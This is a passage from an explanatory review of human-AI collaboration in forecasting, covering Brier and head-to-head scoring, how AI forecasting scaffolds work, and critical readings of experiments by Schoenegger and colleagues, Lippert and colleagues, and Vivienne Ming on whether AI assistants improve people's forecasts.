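# Human-AI collaboration in forecasting, and how far AI forecasters can be trusted

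## What does it mean for people and AI to forecast better together?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, reports, history and experience. Statistical forecasting uses a mathematical model to extrapolate from numerical data. Until recently, only people could make judgmental forecasts. Now AI forecasters, or bots, can too. They use one or more large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) to search for information about a question and output a probability. A hybrid forecast is one that uses both human judgement and an AI forecaster. For example, a person might discuss a question with a chatbot, or a formula might average a crowd's estimate with a bot's.

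*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) uses a real estate example to illustrate the difference between forecasting with a statistical model and forecasting by judgment. A company can compare a property with similar ones and fit a model of next year's price. If a news article then reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting, any reader can see that the price will probably suffer, but the report is hard to include in the model. Some questions have no usable data series. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of estimating the probability that someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years.

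*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecasting question needs a resolution date and a resolution criterion, which defines what counts as a Yes. For instance, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked in its Spring 2026 tournament whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a public share offering before March 15, 2026. Most real concerns start out much vaguer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander began with a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and had to turn it into a question about whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The precise version leaves things out, since a 40% fall would count as a No.

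### Superforecasters and crowds

Superforecasters are the rare people with a documented record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Alur and colleagues write that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own field, and that skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. Metaculus has a group similar to superforecasters, called Pro forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the platform and pays to answer questions.

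A crowd forecast condenses many people's probabilities into one number, usually the median. If five people say 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 90%, the median is 25%, while the mean is 35% because the 90% forecast pulls it up. Metaculus publishes a median that also takes into account how old each forecast is. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says this median beats most of the individual forecasters because it is less noisy, less biased and more often up to date. Prediction markets produce a crowd forecast through trading. A contract pays a fixed amount if the event happens, so a one-dollar contract that sells for 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%, ignoring fees. Prices move with the news. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, the market's odds of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

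### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If 80% is the right probability, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and no other forecast has a lower expected score. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Alur and colleagues report scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which people and AI systems answer the same questions. The median of a group of superforecasters scored 0.111, and the median of a survey of the general public scored 0.145. The mean of the public survey scored 0.159, which is one reason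 to use medians.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. The Metaculus FAQ gives the example of a rule where the score is the probability given to whatever happened, with higher being better. For the chance of rolling a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of *p* for an event with true probability *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest only when *p* equals *q*.

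That formula also shows why a few questions can't reliably separate two forecasters of similar skill. If every event has a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who always says 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and one who always says 70% has an expected score of 0.17. That gap of 0.01 is small compared with the 0.60 difference that the outcome of a single question makes to the better forecaster's score. Over ten independent questions, the worse forecaster has about a 32% chance of getting the better score, which happens whenever three or more of the events fail to occur. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, only after roughly 250 questions.

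Real questions make this worse because many of them depend on each other. Metaculus illustrated the problem in 2024 with a group of questions about which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the virus spreads, many of the 15 resolve Yes together, so the group provides less information than 15 independent questions would. Metaculus responded by giving related questions less weight, so that three logically linked questions, for example, count as one and a half in total.

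Metaculus compares bots with people by a head-to-head score. For each question that both answered, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the people's. A positive score means the bots were more accurate on that question. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score about −22. Metaculus then averages the scores over all questions, and an average of zero means equal accuracy. This score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 99.9% loses far more points than one of 99% if it is wrong, but gains almost nothing over it if it is right.

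In the third quarter of 2024, the bots' average score was −11.3. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) illustrates this score with two forecasters answering a series of coin-flip questions. If one always gave the correct 50% and the other answered 28% or 72% at random, the second would average about −11.3. By Spring 2026, the bots' score was −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are consistent with a small lead for either side.

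A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Liptay found that the 2024 bots' probabilities were too high. When they forecast 29%, the event occurred 12% of the time. A simple adjustment can correct poor calibration, but it can't supply missing knowledge. If half the events in a tournament happen, someone who knows nothing about them can be perfectly calibrated by answering 50% to every question. A skilled forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. On Liptay's questions, the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, while the bots' was only 21 points higher.

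### How an AI forecaster works

Most current systems follow the same sequence, which is run by a program around the language model called a scaffold. The scaffold first gives the model the question, its background and its exact resolution criteria. For its own bots, Metaculus also includes today's date and a summary of recent news in the prompt. Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes before giving a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo.

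The model has to get the news from a search. In a simple scaffold, the programmer fixes the procedure in advance, so the model writes perhaps three queries and the scaffold pastes in the results. In agentic search, the model reads the results of each query before choosing the next, and continues until it has enough information. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses agentic search.

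Next the scaffold repeats the forecast, because one run may miss a key article or start from the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), and language models also vary at random from run to run. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes xAI's Grok system for ForecastBench, which makes eight independent forecasts, with up to six searches in each, and reports their mean. Other systems take the median. Alur and colleagues tried having a language model read all the drafts and choose a final number, but it did worse than the plain mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. It helped to have a supervising model look for points on which the drafts disagree, run further searches to settle them, and then produce the combined forecast.

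The last step is recalibration, a fixed correction to the final probability. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by one constant and adds another. A multiplier above one moves forecasts away from 50%. For example, a multiplier of two squares the odds, so 4 to 1 (80%) becomes 16 to 1 (94%). The added constant shifts all forecasts up or down, which the 2024 bots needed because their forecasts were too high. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses, puts the gain from Platt scaling on earlier bot forecasts at 0.016 Brier points for yes-or-no questions. The Grok system omits this step.

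For example, Alexander gave his question about colds to a system from the company FutureSearch. Within two minutes it had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated a 7% probability and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake, and the question does not resolve until 2040.

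### Ways of combining people and AI

The loosest arrangement is a conversation in which a person asks an AI assistant for base rates, missing evidence or a counter-argument, and then decides on a forecast. In a study of three-person teams in Berkeley, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), some participants adopted the model's answer with little added reasoning, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and some reasoned with it back and forth. An experiment that compares people with AI to people without it groups all of these habits together.

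Advice is a more controlled form of collaboration. The person records a probability, sees the AI forecaster's probability, and may then revise their own. Since both numbers are on record, a researcher can measure how much the person revised their forecast and whether the revision made it more accurate.

AI forecasters can also use human forecasts, such as prediction-market prices. Alur and colleagues ran their system on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions with and without the market price in its prompt. It scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). These were backtests, run after the answers were known. Adding a human forecast to the prompt does not guarantee a gain. An earlier language-model forecaster that also received the price scored 0.109 on the same questions and would have done better by copying the price.

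In averaging, the person or crowd and the AI forecaster each produce a probability without any contact, and a formula then blends the two. On a harder set of 1,610 market questions, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market, but Alur and colleagues found that a blend of the two was more accurate than either alone.

Finally, a person can leave individual questions to a bot and work on the bot, by choosing its models and sources, writing its prompts and studying its errors. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 66% of the prize-winning bot makers in Metaculus' Fall 2025 tournament reviewed their bots' logs or worst misses by hand. Collaboration between people and AI also makes a human baseline harder to define. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so a "human"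 team in a recent tournament may have been a human-AI hybrid.

### Augmentation and complementarity

"Better together" can mean two things. Augmentation means the human-AI hybrid is more accurate than the person alone. Complementarity means it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In the notation of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity requires the hybrid's loss to be smaller than min(*L*<sub>AI</sub>, *L*<sub>H</sub>), the lower of the two separate losses.

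Suppose a person has a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better), an AI forecaster scores 0.12, and the person with the AI's help scores 0.15. This is augmentation, because the person did better with the AI than without it, but it is not complementarity, because the AI did better alone. One commentator can truthfully report that the AI made the person a quarter more accurate, and another that the person made the AI's forecast worse. Many disputes in this field arise from that difference. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool for analysts who will make the forecasts anyway needs to compare 0.15 with 0.20, while one deciding whether the analysts should be involved at all needs to compare it with 0.12. The answer can also change as models improve. If the AI had scored 0.18 alone, the combined score of 0.15 would have shown complementarity, but a better model released the next year could end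 it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The experiments covered many kinds of task, not forecasting in particular. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the human and the AI by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons included a test of the AI working alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the human checks on the automated pipeline were small.

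Which partner is stronger seems to matter a great deal. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same overall pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations in that earlier analysis gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. This would be a problem for forecasting if AI is already the stronger partner. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best people on standard questions, but Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes this in *Not So Fast*.

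A person and a stronger AI can still do better together than either alone, but only if the person is right on some items where the AI is wrong and there is a way to identify those items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The AI's confidence did not help identify these items, and combining the two raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), by contrast, people who made stock decisions with a language model's advice did about 10% better than the stronger of the human-only and AI-only arrangements.

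## Does an AI assistant improve people's forecasts?

The best-known early test of AI assistance in forecasting took place on November 21, 2023. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), a team that included Philip Tetlock, gave members of the public a chatbot to consult while they forecast six quantities. Their paper, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, reports that a capable assistant reduced forecasters' errors by about a quarter. Earlier hybrid systems had combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models, and one called SAGE had outperformed its human-only baseline. Unlike those systems, a language model could discuss a question with the forecaster.

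AI still looked like a poor forecaster on its own. In an earlier tournament, OpenAI's GPT-4 had done significantly worse than the median of the human crowd and not significantly better than a strategy that used no information.

### How the experiment worked

Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone received $5, and three people drawn at random from the top ten forecasters won a further $100. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, which stops a team from trying several tests and reporting only the most favorable result. Following that plan, they excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or did not use the chatbot, which left 991.

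Participants forecast six numbers that would become known at the end of December, more than five weeks later: the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean that month, the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the number of commercial flights in operation on December 31, the number of AI papers posted to the preprint site arXiv during December, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The Brier score does not apply because none of the forecasts were probabilities.

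The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots, all with the same web page design. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then a new model from OpenAI. The researchers instructed one, the superforecasting assistant, to start from base rates, adjust for the particular case, weigh the arguments on both sides and give a range of uncertainty. They instructed the other, the biased assistant, to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and make all of this sound reasonable. Both would give a forecast on request, discuss the participant's own forecast or answer other questions, for up to 25 messages. The control group's chatbot ran on DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions to give general help but no forecasts. Participants had to send their chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked.

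The researchers measured each forecast's error as the absolute difference between the forecast and the true value. To limit the influence of outliers, they replaced the most extreme 5% of answers with less extreme values, a procedure called winsorizing. They then divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question, so that errors on flights and exchange rates could be compared on the same scale, and capped the result at three standard deviations. A participant's error score is the average over the six questions, and lower is better.

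### The main result

The control group's average error score was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for people with the superforecasting assistant and 0.60 for people with the biased assistant. Both differences from the control group were statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.13 to 0.26 for the superforecasting assistant and 0.16 to 0.29 for the biased one. The two assistant groups did not differ significantly from each other.

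The preprint's abstract gives a single gain of 23% for both assistants, while the published article, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), gives a range of 24% to 28%. That range can be calculated from the preprint's own results, since its differences of 0.20 and 0.23 are 24% and 28% of 0.82. Both versions' percentages are reductions in the average error score. The published article also calls the biased assistant "noisy", and its abstract ends with a warning about outliers that the preprint's abstract lacks.

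The table below gives each group's average error score on each question, followed by the percentage by which each assistant missed when the researchers asked it directly.

| Question | Control group | With superforecasting assistant | With biased assistant | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Transportation Average | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −6% | +13% |
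| Arrivals by sea | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.92 | 2.02 | 1.41 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.46 | −55% | +322% |
| Dollar-rouble rate | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.72 | −15% | +70% |
| All six | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.60 | | |
| All except the hash rate | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.44 | | |

The hash rate question stands out. The hash rate is the number of calculations per second that computers on the Bitcoin network perform as they compete to add new transactions, and the question asked for it in terahashes (trillions of calculations) per second. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Tops $1.5 Billion, the Highest in Two Years* (2023) reported a December average of 507 exahashes per second, or 507 million terahashes. Many participants entered far smaller numbers. The median forecast of people with the biased assistant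 was higher by a factor of about 100,000.

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some people forecast the price of a bitcoin instead. Yuan's *Bitcoin Achieves Record Hash Rate as 2023 Ends* gives the year-end price as $42,300. People with the biased assistant were at most half as likely to give a number that could have been the price. Some people may also have confused the units, since anyone who read "500 exahashes" and typed 500 would have been wrong by a factor of a million. The researchers are unsure why users of the biased assistant made this mistake less often than users of the superforecasting assistant.

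The scoring method magnified the problem. Guesses of 500 and 40,000 both miss by almost exactly 507 million, so the question mainly separated people who had the right scale from people who did not. It produced more than half of the superforecasting group's total error. When the researchers dropped it, the superforecasting assistant moved ahead of the biased one. In the published figures, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29% (43% and 28% in the preprint), and the difference between them became significant.

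Dropping a question that many people misunderstood is reasonable, but the researchers decided to do it after seeing the data, so the 41% is weaker evidence than the preregistered result. The biased assistant's users had lower errors on the Dow and on flights as well as on the hash rate, even though the assistant's own forecasts for the Dow and flights were worse.

### Skill, crowds and difficulty

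Studies of consultants, customer-support agents and programmers had found that AI helps weaker workers most, and Schoenegger and colleagues predicted the same for forecasters. They ranked participants by skill using three warm-up questions, then split them into a top and a bottom half. The questions covered US petrol prices, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and whether Mike Johnson would lose his position as Speaker of the House. The ranking combined accuracy on these questions with how well each person guessed the other participants' average answers.

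The superforecasting assistant lowered the error score by 0.24 in the less skilled half and by 0.15 in the more skilled half. The difference of 0.09 is in the predicted direction but is not significant (p = 0.10). With a standard error of 0.06, the data are compatible with equal gains for the two halves, but also with nearly all of the gain going to the less skilled. The measure of skill is also rough, because it uses three questions, one of which was close to a certainty.

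An assistant could help individuals and still make a crowd forecast worse. If everyone consults the same model, their errors may be in the same direction, and taking the median will not cancel them. Schoenegger and colleagues checked for this by comparing the accuracy of each group's median, but did not directly test how much the forecasts varied. Over all six questions, the biased assistant's group had the best median score at 0.39, against 0.49 for the superforecasting group and 0.52 for the control group. Without the hash rate question, the biased group had the worst score at 0.26, against 0.10 and 0.13. The researchers concluded that the evidence on crowds was mixed.

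When the hash rate is excluded, the biased assistant reduced individuals' average error from 0.61 to 0.44 but doubled their median error from 0.13 to 0.26. This suggests that it stopped people from giving wild answers, which distort an average more than a median, but pushed most of its users in the same wrong direction. The superforecasting assistant also reduced the average error much more than the median, which fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, with overlapping confidence intervals.

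If those figures are the errors of the median forecasts, an organization that already pools many people's forecasts had little to gain from the assistant. But the preprint's description isn't entirely clear, and the researchers may instead have taken the median of the individual scores. The figures would then apply to a typical participant and be of little use for judging crowds.

To test whether the assistants' benefit depended on difficulty, a tenth of the control group rated how hard each question was, and they rated the hash rate and sea arrivals hardest. Neither assistant's benefit differed significantly between hard and easy questions. When the hash rate was excluded, sea arrivals was the only hard question left. The superforecasting assistant helped significantly more on it than on the easy questions, and the biased assistant helped significantly less. The superforecasting assistant's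 own forecast of sea arrivals was 20% too high and the biased assistant's was 471% too high, so this result may show only that the superforecasting assistant gave much better advice on migration.

### What the comparison can show

Every participant had a chatbot, so the gain of 24% to 28% is the advantage of GPT-4-Turbo with forecasting instructions over DaVinci-003 without them. No group forecast without AI. The gain over unaided forecasting would be larger if DaVinci-003 provided useful background, and smaller or possibly zero if it misled or distracted people. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this control because it resembled the free chatbots already available, which is a sensible standard for judging whether a better assistant is worth having. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out from their data that people do worse with an AI assistant than without one, though they think this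 unlikely.

The small number of questions is at least as serious a limit. With 991 participants, the experiment gives good evidence that other similar people would show the same gain on the same six questions, but much weaker evidence about other questions. Each assistant's users beat the control group on five of the six questions. If an assistant made no difference and each question were a coin flip, its users would win on at least five about 11% of the time. The effect of removing the hash rate question also shows how much one question can matter in so small a set.

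The questions also all asked for a quantity a few weeks ahead, and for most such quantities the current value is already a good forecast. A chatbot can therefore provide most of the answer by giving, for example, the rough number of flights on a normal day. This may help less with a question such as whether a ceasefire will hold, where the hard part is weighing evidence about a single event.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave developers until January 4, 2024, four days after the experiment's last question resolved, to move off DaVinci-003. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo for shutdown in October 2026, though one developer replied that access had already ended in March. Later experiments have had to use other models, so they test the general claim that AI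 assistance improves forecasts, not this particular result.

### Why would a bad assistant help?

The biased assistant gave worse forecasts than the superforecasting assistant on all six questions, but its users still did better than the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues infer that the benefit came mainly from GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning ability, regardless of its instructions, though several other explanations also fit the data.

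Talking to the assistant may have made people think harder. The control group also had to use a chatbot, so consulting one cannot by itself explain the gain. But a conversation with GPT-4-Turbo was probably more stimulating than one with DaVinci-003, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the content of the advice.

The assistants may also have helped by giving people a number to start from. Even a forecast that is 50% too high helps someone who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. In line with this, error scores varied less in both assistant groups than in the control group on every question. Most of the biased assistant's overall advantage came from its users making fewer forecasts with errors extreme enough to be capped.

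But starting numbers do not fully explain the hash rate result. Both assistants gave a direct forecast of the right scale, one 49% too low and the other 57% too high, yet only the biased assistant's users forecast it better than the control group. The biased assistant's instructions required a number with every forecast, and people may have found it easier to copy a single confident number than an estimate surrounded by qualifications.

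Both assistants could also supply background facts, such as what a hash rate is and roughly how large it had been, though these facts may have been out of date. The superforecasting assistant's forecast works out to about 260 million terahashes per second, and TheEnergyMag reports that the network had first averaged 250 million a year earlier. A year-old figure was still valuable to someone who would otherwise have typed 40,000. The assistant's other large miss, on AI papers, was also an underestimate of a number that had been growing quickly.

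Both assistants ran on the same model, so the experiment can separate the effect of good instructions from that of bad ones. On the five questions other than the hash rate, people did 0.17 better than the control group with the biased assistant and 0.26 better with the superforecasting one. About two thirds of the superforecasting assistant's gain therefore came even with bad advice, and the remaining third depended on the advice being good.

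That third may come more from the harm done by the biased instructions than from the benefit of the superforecasting ones. accelxr's *Automated Oracle* describes a later test by Schoenegger, Tetlock and others, in which the choice among 38 prompts barely affected the forecasting accuracy of four models. An unmodified GPT-4-Turbo might have helped people as much as the superforecasting version did, but no group in the earlier experiment used one.

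An experiment would need more groups to tell whether an assistant helps by making people think more, by giving them a number to start from, or by supplying facts. One group could use an assistant that explains the background but refuses to forecast, and another could see only the AI's forecast, with no conversation. It would also help to record each person's forecast before they consult the AI.

### Was the hybrid better than the AI alone?

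The title of Ross Dawson's popular article about the preprint, *Humans + AI forecasting far outperforms either alone*, makes a claim that the experiment did not test. The experiment measured the accuracy of people using three different chatbots, but did not compare them with people alone or with the AI alone.

The preprint's discussion encourages the misreading by concluding that a human in the loop significantly improves a language model's forecasts. That conclusion relies on GPT-4's weak performance in the earlier tournament, which used yes-or-no questions. In separate work, the group studied averages of several language models' forecasts without human help (data in Schoenegger, 2024, *LLM Crowd Forecasting*). The researchers also asked each assistant for its own forecasts on the six questions in this experiment, but they reported those results as percentage errors and the participants'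 results in control-group standard deviations, and a reader can't convert one into the other without the raw forecasts.

The superforecasting assistant's own forecasts were off by 4% on flights and 6% on the Dow, so its users would have had little room to improve on them. Its forecast for AI papers was 55% too low, and someone who knew how fast the field was growing could have improved it a good deal. Schoenegger and colleagues expected any human contribution to be temporary. They compared forecasting with chess, where a human with a computer could outplay a computer alone from about 1994 to 2004, before the programs became too strong for human help to matter.

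## Has that improvement been replicated, and who benefits?

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2023 assistant experiment with newer models, though Schoenegger and colleagues called for more research on how robust their result is. A current model would probably give better advice, but the free chatbots that people would otherwise use have improved too, so a new experiment could find a larger or smaller gain than the original 24% to 28%.

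Other studies have tested a similar idea with different tasks, participants and comparisons, so they are evidence about the general claim but not about the original result.

### Predicting the results of research

The study with the closest design took place in Auckland about a month before the assistant experiment, so it is not a replication either. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could help people, mostly students, predict the results of an experiment on anger at work.

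In the anger experiment, 7,665 people from 23 countries each saw a man or a woman respond to a workplace incident, either angrily or not. They then rated that person on six characteristics, such as competence, warmth and dominance. Each effect to be predicted was the difference anger made to a rating. There were 24 effects, because the experimenters calculated all six separately for male and female targets and for male and female raters. Lippert and colleagues knew the results, but these were unpublished and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the data were unlikely to include them.

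Participants had 25 minutes to predict all 24 effects without help and another 25 minutes to revise their predictions. Lippert and colleagues randomly assigned 116 participants to revise with a GPT-4 chatbot and 107 to revise with web search but no AI. This design avoids two weaknesses of the assistant experiment because it records each person's predictions before they see any AI advice and compares the chatbot with a tool people already use.

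The median participant's average squared error fell significantly with the chatbot, from 0.27 to 0.23 (p = 0.005). With web search it fell from 0.30 to 0.28, which was not significant. The difference between the two improvements was also not significant (p = 0.11), so these results don't establish that the chatbot helped more than web search. Mean error fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, 17% with the chatbot (from 0.42 to 0.35) and 16% with web search (from 0.57 to 0.48). The chatbot users' final predictions were more accurate than the web users', but so were their initial ones. No group revised its predictions without help, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from having a second look.

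GPT-4 did much better alone than the students did with its help. In 50 runs of the same task, its median error was 0.09, equal to that of 119 researchers who had made predictions for the original project. The students' results therefore show augmentation but not complementarity. They closed only 0.04 of the 0.18 gap between their first predictions and GPT-4's, and most would have done better by copying a typical GPT-4 answer. However, they wrote their own prompts, so GPT-4 may have given them worse predictions than it gave in those 50 runs.

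The error of the crowd's averaged predictions also fell, from 0.13 to 0.08 in the chatbot group and from 0.17 to 0.13 in the web group. The average of GPT-4's 50 answers had an error of 0.03. These figures rest on less evidence than 24 effects might suggest, because gender made little difference to the ratings and the main challenge was to predict how anger would affect six characteristics.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and software trade in the same prediction markets on whether published findings would replicate. The researchers had trained the software traders, which were not language models, on the outcomes of 402 earlier replication studies. Markets that included people roughly matched or beat software-only markets on accuracy in four fields, but were less accurate in marketing and education.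 With only five studies per field, chance could easily have produced either result.

### The Berkeley pilot

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Vivienne Ming's pilot study in Berkeley, used live questions with yes-or-no outcomes, which makes it closer to ordinary forecasting. Ming argues that the benefit of AI depends on how a person uses it, and that a few people who use it well can match or beat a prediction market.

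Ming recruited participants by flyer and put 78 of them into 26 three-person teams. Twelve teams worked without AI, and each of the other 14 had access to one of four models: Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen3 (8B), GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro. Each team received ten questions drawn at random from 30 on the prediction market Polymarket, covering economics, business and international relations. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Team members worked together, but each entered their own probability. Ming also had the four models answer all 30 questions alone.

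After the forecasts, Ming sorted the AI users into "Automators", who mostly copied the model; "Validators", who used it to check a guess; and "Cyborgs", who reasoned with it back and forth. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 25.

| Forecaster | People | Scaled Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
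| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| AI models alone (mean of four) | | 5.5 | |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 | |

The table omits the most important comparison for judging the value of an assistant, which is between all AI users and people without AI. The 42 AI users averaged 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 of people without AI and far worse than the models' 5.5. Ming argues that this average hides the important differences between users, but an employer who gives a team access to AI can't choose in advance how each person will use it. Ming doesn't say that teams were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so the groups may have differed from the start.

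Ming did not assign the styles, so the table cannot show that a style caused good or bad forecasts. People who reasoned back and forth with a model may already have been better forecasters, or may have had a better model. Ming does not report which models the Cyborgs used, or whether whoever sorted the participants knew their scores. The labels also fit the results poorly. People who mostly copied a model should score about the same as it did, but the Automators averaged 10.4, while even the weakest model scored 7.1.

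The two most striking results each come from nine people. The Validators scored worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question, though their confidence interval includes 25. The Cyborgs beat each of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6, but their lead over the models' average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Ming analyzed participants as if they were independent, although teammates had the same ten questions and discussed them. The nine Cyborgs could have come from as few as three teams, in which case one well-informed member or an easy set of questions could account for much of their success.

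Ming writes that the Cyborgs "matched or exceeded" the market, but their score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5, so the data show at most that they came close. Coming close would mean little if they could see the market price, because copying it would give almost the same score. Ming does not report whether they could see it, but notes that they discussed what the market might be missing. The pilot also did not control when people made their forecasts relative to when the price was recorded, which Ming plans to correct in a larger study.

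Some of the statistics are hard to explain. Ming excluded one participant whose Brier score was −0.005. An average of squares can't be negative, so there must have been an error in recording or calculating it, and the same error could have affected other scores. The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. The interval for people without AI implies that their scores typically differed from the average by only about 0.9 points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers 80% to ten independent questions would score 4 or 64 on each, and by chance alone their average would typically differ from the expected 16 by about 8 points. Ming acknowledges that the scores varied little, but doesn't explain why.

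Ming gave participants reasoning tests and personality questionnaires to find out who benefits. Cyborgs scored much higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking (the tendency to consider other people's points of view). The difference in humility was 4.1 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. Across all AI users, though, these traits were modestly linked to accuracy. Perspective-taking had a correlation of −0.32 with forecasting error (p = 0.04), while the correlations for humility and curiosity were not statistically significant. Ming tested several traits, so one result at that level could be due to chance.

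Ming also concludes that AI makes raw intelligence less important, but the data do not establish this. General cognitive ability had a correlation of about −0.45 with error among people without AI and −0.10 among people with it. With groups of 35 and 42 people, a standard test of the difference between those correlations gives p = 0.11.

A separate group of 30 people used a model that Ming had set up to ask questions and withhold answers. The assistant experiment had no such group. Nine of the 30 became Cyborgs and scored 4.2, while nine of the 42 people with ordinary AI became Cyborgs. The people who would otherwise have copied the model scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that the Automators gained from the model's answers and not from consulting it. Users rated the questioning model about 1 or 2 out of 10. It was a retrained version of the weakest open model,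 so a better one might have helped more.

Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger, preregistered one that will, where feasible, experimentally vary how people use AI. Until that study is done, the idea that a particular style of collaboration beats both the person and the model working alone is a hypothesis worth testing.

### Which people and tasks gain most?

There are few forecasting experiments, so research on other tasks is a useful check. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

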